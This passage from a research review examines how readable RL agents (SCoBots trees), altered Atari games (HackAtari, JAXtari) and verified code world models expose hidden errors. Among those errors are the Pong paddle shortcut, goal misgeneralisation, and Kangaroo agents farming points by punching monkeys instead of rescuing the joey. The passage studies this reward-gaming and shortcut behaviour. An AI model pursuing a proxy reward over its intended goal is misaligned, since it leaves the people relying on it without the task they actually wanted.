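The readable agent had therefore learned to follow the opponent's paddle, just as the opaque ones had. People reading its tree could suspect this, and tests in the altered game confirmed it. A person also had to decide that this was an error, since following the opponent's paddle works well as long as the opponent follows the ball.

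### Wrong goals and wrong rewards

A related problem is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only during training. For example, if a coin is always at the right-hand end of the training levels, an agent may learn to run to the right, and it will run past a coin placed anywhere else. Delfosse and colleagues describe the Pong error in similar terms. The agent learned to line up with the opponent's paddle instead of catching the ball, and the error didn't show until lining up with the paddle no longer caught the ball.

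In other cases the problem is the reward. In the Atari game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey, but she can earn more points by staying on the bottom floor and punching monkeys, which is what SCoBots learned to do. They completed the level only after their designers added a reward for getting closer to the joey. Inspecting the original agent's tree could show what it was doing, but would not reveal a mistake in its learning, because it had correctly learned what earned points.

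Readable rules did not help with the difficult reward in Skiing, where the agent learns only at the end of a run how many gates it has passed. SCoBots scored −23,004, the same as the neural agent and worse than random play, which scores −17,098. Extra rewards for approaching the flags and for speed raised this to −6,530, fairly close to the human score of −4,336. Human guidance can also do harm, as in Boxing, where SCoBots scored 97 without it and 69 with it.

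### Easier games, lower scores

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) introduces HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 altered versions of 33 Atari games, to find out how often agents make such errors in games other than Pong. Most of the changes make a game easier or affect only its appearance. An agent that does worse on an easier version probably relied on something other than the task itself, because added difficulty can't explain the drop.

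The researchers made the changes by overwriting values in the game's memory during play. In "lazy enemy" Pong, for instance, the opponent's paddle stays still whenever the ball is moving towards the agent. Most of the agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames, and they played the altered versions without further training. These are some of their scores before and after a change:

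| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy enemy | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway, stationary cars | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite, stationary ice floes | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Boxing, red player | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

IMPALA, a model-free agent that learns from many games running in parallel, coped best among the neural agents that play from pixels. Its average over all the altered versions stayed above the human reference, but it lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games that the researchers also tested on people.

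The paper reports 128 human participants in one place and 134 in another. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played an altered version for 15. Scores rose sharply in 11 games and moderately in two. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the altered version adds police cars that constantly chase the player, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze is different.

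This comparison favours people in one respect, because they could keep learning while they played the altered version, whereas the agents' weights were fixed. People always played that version last, so extra practice may explain some of their improvement, but it hardly explains DQN's failure in Freeway. DQN got its chicken across the busy road 27 times per game, but never when the cars had stopped.

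A low score also doesn't show what caused it. The Freeway agents may have learned to wait for each car to pass, which never happens when the cars stand still. The Kangaroo agents may have lost their points because there were no monkeys left to punch. Waiting for cars would be a shortcut, while punching monkeys is what the game's reward encourages. For Pong, researchers know which cue the agents used, largely because they could read a tree.

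Newer software makes such tests easier. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rewrites more than 45 Atari games as source code that researchers can edit. This allows changes that were impossible when researchers could only overwrite a game's memory, such as moving the ladders in Kangaroo. On 15 of these games, PPO agents again usually did worse after a change and rarely did better.

### Objects help more with colours than with rules

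SCoBots had the smallest overall loss of any agent in the HackAtari study, about 20%, and lost less than 30% on nine of the 15 games. Their design combines named objects, relations and a decision tree. The result is good evidence that this combination helps, but other object-centric agents did less well.

Two of the others were PPO agents that saw a simplified picture of the game. One saw the objects on a black background ("object masks"), and the other saw every object as a plain white box ("binary masks"):

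| Game and change | Full picture | Object masks | Binary masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, red player | 99 → −1 | 94 → 80 | 96 → 96 |
| Freeway, stationary cars | 31 → 8 | 33 → 0 | 33 → 0 |
| Frostbite, stationary ice floes | 301 → 9 | 278 → 11 | 290 → 4 |

A new colour did not affect the agent with binary masks, because its input contains no colours. AXIOM similarly coped with new colours once it identified objects by shape alone. But agents with either kind of mask failed when the cars or the ice floes stopped moving. An agent can find the objects and still not act correctly when their behaviour changes.

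The form of the input also matters. In their work on object-centric attention, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues trained PPO agents on several kinds of input, and all the agents reached the maximum score of 21 in ordinary Pong. Against the lazy enemy, the agent with the full picture scored −4, the one with object masks scored 20, and the one with an explicit list of objects and their properties scored −21, the worst possible score.

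The researchers concluded that an agent doesn't need symbols to avoid the Pong shortcut. They think the masks helped because a convolutional network relates nearby objects, and the ball touches the agent's paddle while the opponent's paddle is always on the far side.

However, object masks can hide information the agent needs. In River Raid, the player flies a plane along a river, and the masks hide the river. When the researchers straightened the river, the score with object masks fell from 7,939 to 2,904, while the score with the full picture fell only from 7,849 to 6,689. The agent using masks had probably memorised the river's course.

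Lists of objects can work much better if they give each object's position and velocity relative to the player instead of a corner of the screen. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) tested this with a neural network in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*. If the whole scene moves ten pixels to the right, the player-relative input stays the same, so the agent has to learn each response only once. On HackAtari variations, this agent lost 4% of its score, while the same network with ordinary screen positions lost 30%.

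This agent gained robustness from structure, but its policy is still an opaque network. Its input also doesn't rule out the Pong shortcut, in which the SCoBots tree relied on the height of the opponent's paddle relative to the agent's own.

### A program that passed every test

A code world model can be wrong because it omits something. Agents that use such models usually accept a program once it reproduces all the recorded play. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows that an agent can still lose with a program that passes this test.

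The test used a simplified chess game on a 5 × 5 board, taken from Lehrach and colleagues' study of board and card games. Aguilar Martín added a rule that the player with more pieces wins if both generals are still alive after 100 moves in total. This rule decides only 2.5% of games between players who move at random, but about half of games between competent players.

A program that leaves out the rule can match every transition in a sample of random games. It was also right about at least 98% of the states that its planner examined. Yet it scored only 40.4%, counting a draw as half a win, against an opponent that used the same planner with the true rules. When both players had the true rules, the corresponding score was 49.5%, so the missing rule lowered the score by 9.1 percentage points. Each figure comes from 2,400 games.

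For that measurement, Aguilar Martín used a hand-written program that differed from the true game only in the missing rule. Programs that GPT-5.4-mini wrote from the incomplete rules did worse. Nine of 20 passed the test, and these lowered their players' results by 0.154 of a win per game, perhaps because they had other small faults. In all nine cases, the missing rule had never decided a game in the sample.

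Reading the program doesn't necessarily expose this kind of error, because every line may be correct even though a rule is missing. Only a reader who already knows the rule can look for it and get a definite answer, as Aguilar Martín did to check whether each program had learned it.

### How often a test misses a rule

Aguilar Martín gives a formula for the harm to expect when a program leaves out a rule and random games are the only test:

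harm = play cost × (1 − rarity)^N

The play cost is the loss in win rate, here 0.091. Rarity is the probability that one random game reveals the rule, so a smaller number means a rarer rule. N is the number of random games in the test. Each game fails to reveal the rule with probability 1 − rarity, and the games are independent, so multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that all N of them miss it. With a rarity of 2.5%, the results are:

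| Random games in the test | Chance that all miss the rule | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 0.055 |
| 40 | 36% | 0.033 |
| 200 | 0.6% | 0.0006 |

The expected harm is an average that includes the cases in which the test rejects the faulty program. If a faulty program passes, its player suffers the full harm of 0.091, regardless of how many games the test used.

In this game, 200 random games are nearly always enough for the rule to appear at least once. But if the rule appeared in only one random game in 100,000, a sample of 200 would miss it 99.8% of the time, and reducing the chance of missing it to 5% would take about 300,000 games.

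A rule is dangerous only if it is rare in random play and common in good play. Aguilar Martín tried adding rules to Connect Four and found none that was both. Every added rule that strongly affected good play also decided at least 12% of random games, so 40 random games would reveal it more than 99% of the time. In tests on several small games with complete written rules, the programs that passed were also right, or very nearly right, in the states the planner visited.

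### Testing where good players go

A better test includes states that competent play reaches. Aguilar Martín showed this with Beacon, a small game with hidden information in which good play always reaches a region that random play almost never does. One program guessed the hidden information wrongly in that region, yet it passed a test of 2,000 random games with no errors in 8,156 checks. It then lost every game it played. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game by a trusted planner revealed four errors, enough to reject the program.

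A proof also supports testing in this way. It shows that a fault can reduce performance by at most the probability that the planner consults the faulty part of the program at least once during a game, so a fault that the planner never consults does no harm.

This remedy requires a competent player and the true game. An agent that is still learning has no trusted planner, but as its play improves, it can keep comparing its predictions with what happens. Perfect predictions during its early, mostly random play do not prove that its program is right.

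Finding the error may not be enough to fix it. When Aguilar Martín gave GPT-5.4 models 54 real examples of the missing rule, they didn't add it, and their programs stalled at 95.9% accuracy. When the written instructions included the rule, GPT-5.4-mini coded it correctly on the first attempt, and the program played about as well as one using the true rules.

Aguilar Martín concludes that these models translated rules into code but did not infer them from examples. This conclusion may not hold for other models and setups. WorldCoder learned an unfamiliar teleporter rule from its own play, and by late 2026 newer models had worked out the unstated rules of nearly all the ARC-AGI-3 games.

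### Edits, separate tests and proofs

Explicit structure is more useful once someone suspects an error, partly because it lets people make targeted edits. The SCoBots designers removed a single object from a list, and a programmer who knows the tiebreak rule could add it to the chess program in a few lines. People still have to test such edits, because even a sensible change can make an agent worse.

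People can also test the parts separately. To see how much SCoBots depended on perfect object detection, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues made the extractor miss 5% of objects and added random errors of about three pixels to the positions of the rest. In versions that kept the neural network instead of the tree, performance dropped noticeably only in Kangaroo.

In a code world model, a good result for one function is not evidence that the others are correct. Aguilar Martín had a language model write a program for a version of tic-tac-toe that hides information from the players, without telling the model that anything was hidden. The program correctly predicted the effect of every move, but it correctly predicted what a player would see in only 2% of cases.

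In small cases, people can prove that a program is correct. Aguilar Martín checked a program for ordinary tic-tac-toe in all 5,478 positions that can occur, with all 16,167 possible moves, and found no error in anything the planner uses. The program listed legal moves in 880 positions where the game was already over, but the planner never uses those moves. This method soon becomes impractical, since Trike, another board game in the study, has over 3 million reachable positions even on a small board.

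For a policy made of formulas, algebra can cover infinitely many states at once. In two worked examples, Kohler and colleagues' MountainCar policy pushed the car in the direction in which it was already moving, which suggests a simple rule. Comparing its formulas for "push right" and "push left" shows that "push right" has the higher score whenever the car's position p and velocity v satisfy

v > 0.0443p + 0.0133

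At p = −0.5, this means any velocity above about −0.009. A car rolling slowly to the left at v = −0.005 therefore gets a push to the right, so the simple rule is wrong for slow cars. The policy may still get the car up the hill, but proving that would also require the equations for the car's motion.

A proof also shows only that a program meets a written requirement. If the requirement leaves out the tiebreak rule, a chess program without the rule will pass.

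### The same error in a neural agent

People can find and fix the Pong shortcut in a neural agent too, but they have less to go on:

| Task | SCoBots | Neural agent that plays from pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect an error | Read the tree | Change the game and see whether play gets worse |
| Find the cause | The tree names the opponent's paddle | Change one object at a time, or change the network's activity |
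| Fix it | Remove the opponent from the inputs and retrain | Mask the picture or vary the opponent, and retrain |
| Check the result | Read the new tree and test it on altered games | Test it on altered games |

To find the cause inside the network, researchers could probe for the height of the opponent's paddle and change the activity that represents it, as in the Sokoban studies. This takes much more work than reading one path through a tree, and they would first have to suspect that the paddle was the cause.

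A fix is also harder to confirm. An agent that trains against a more varied opponent may learn to follow the ball, or it may pick up another cue instead. With the software by Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, a PPO agent can now train from pixels for 100 million steps in under an hour on one graphics processor. Researchers can therefore test many variations, but they can only check for cues they have thought of.

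A readable agent can help even when people end up using a different one. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues avoided the Pong shortcut with a neural network and a masked picture, but they knew to test for the shortcut because the SCoBots tree had already revealed it.
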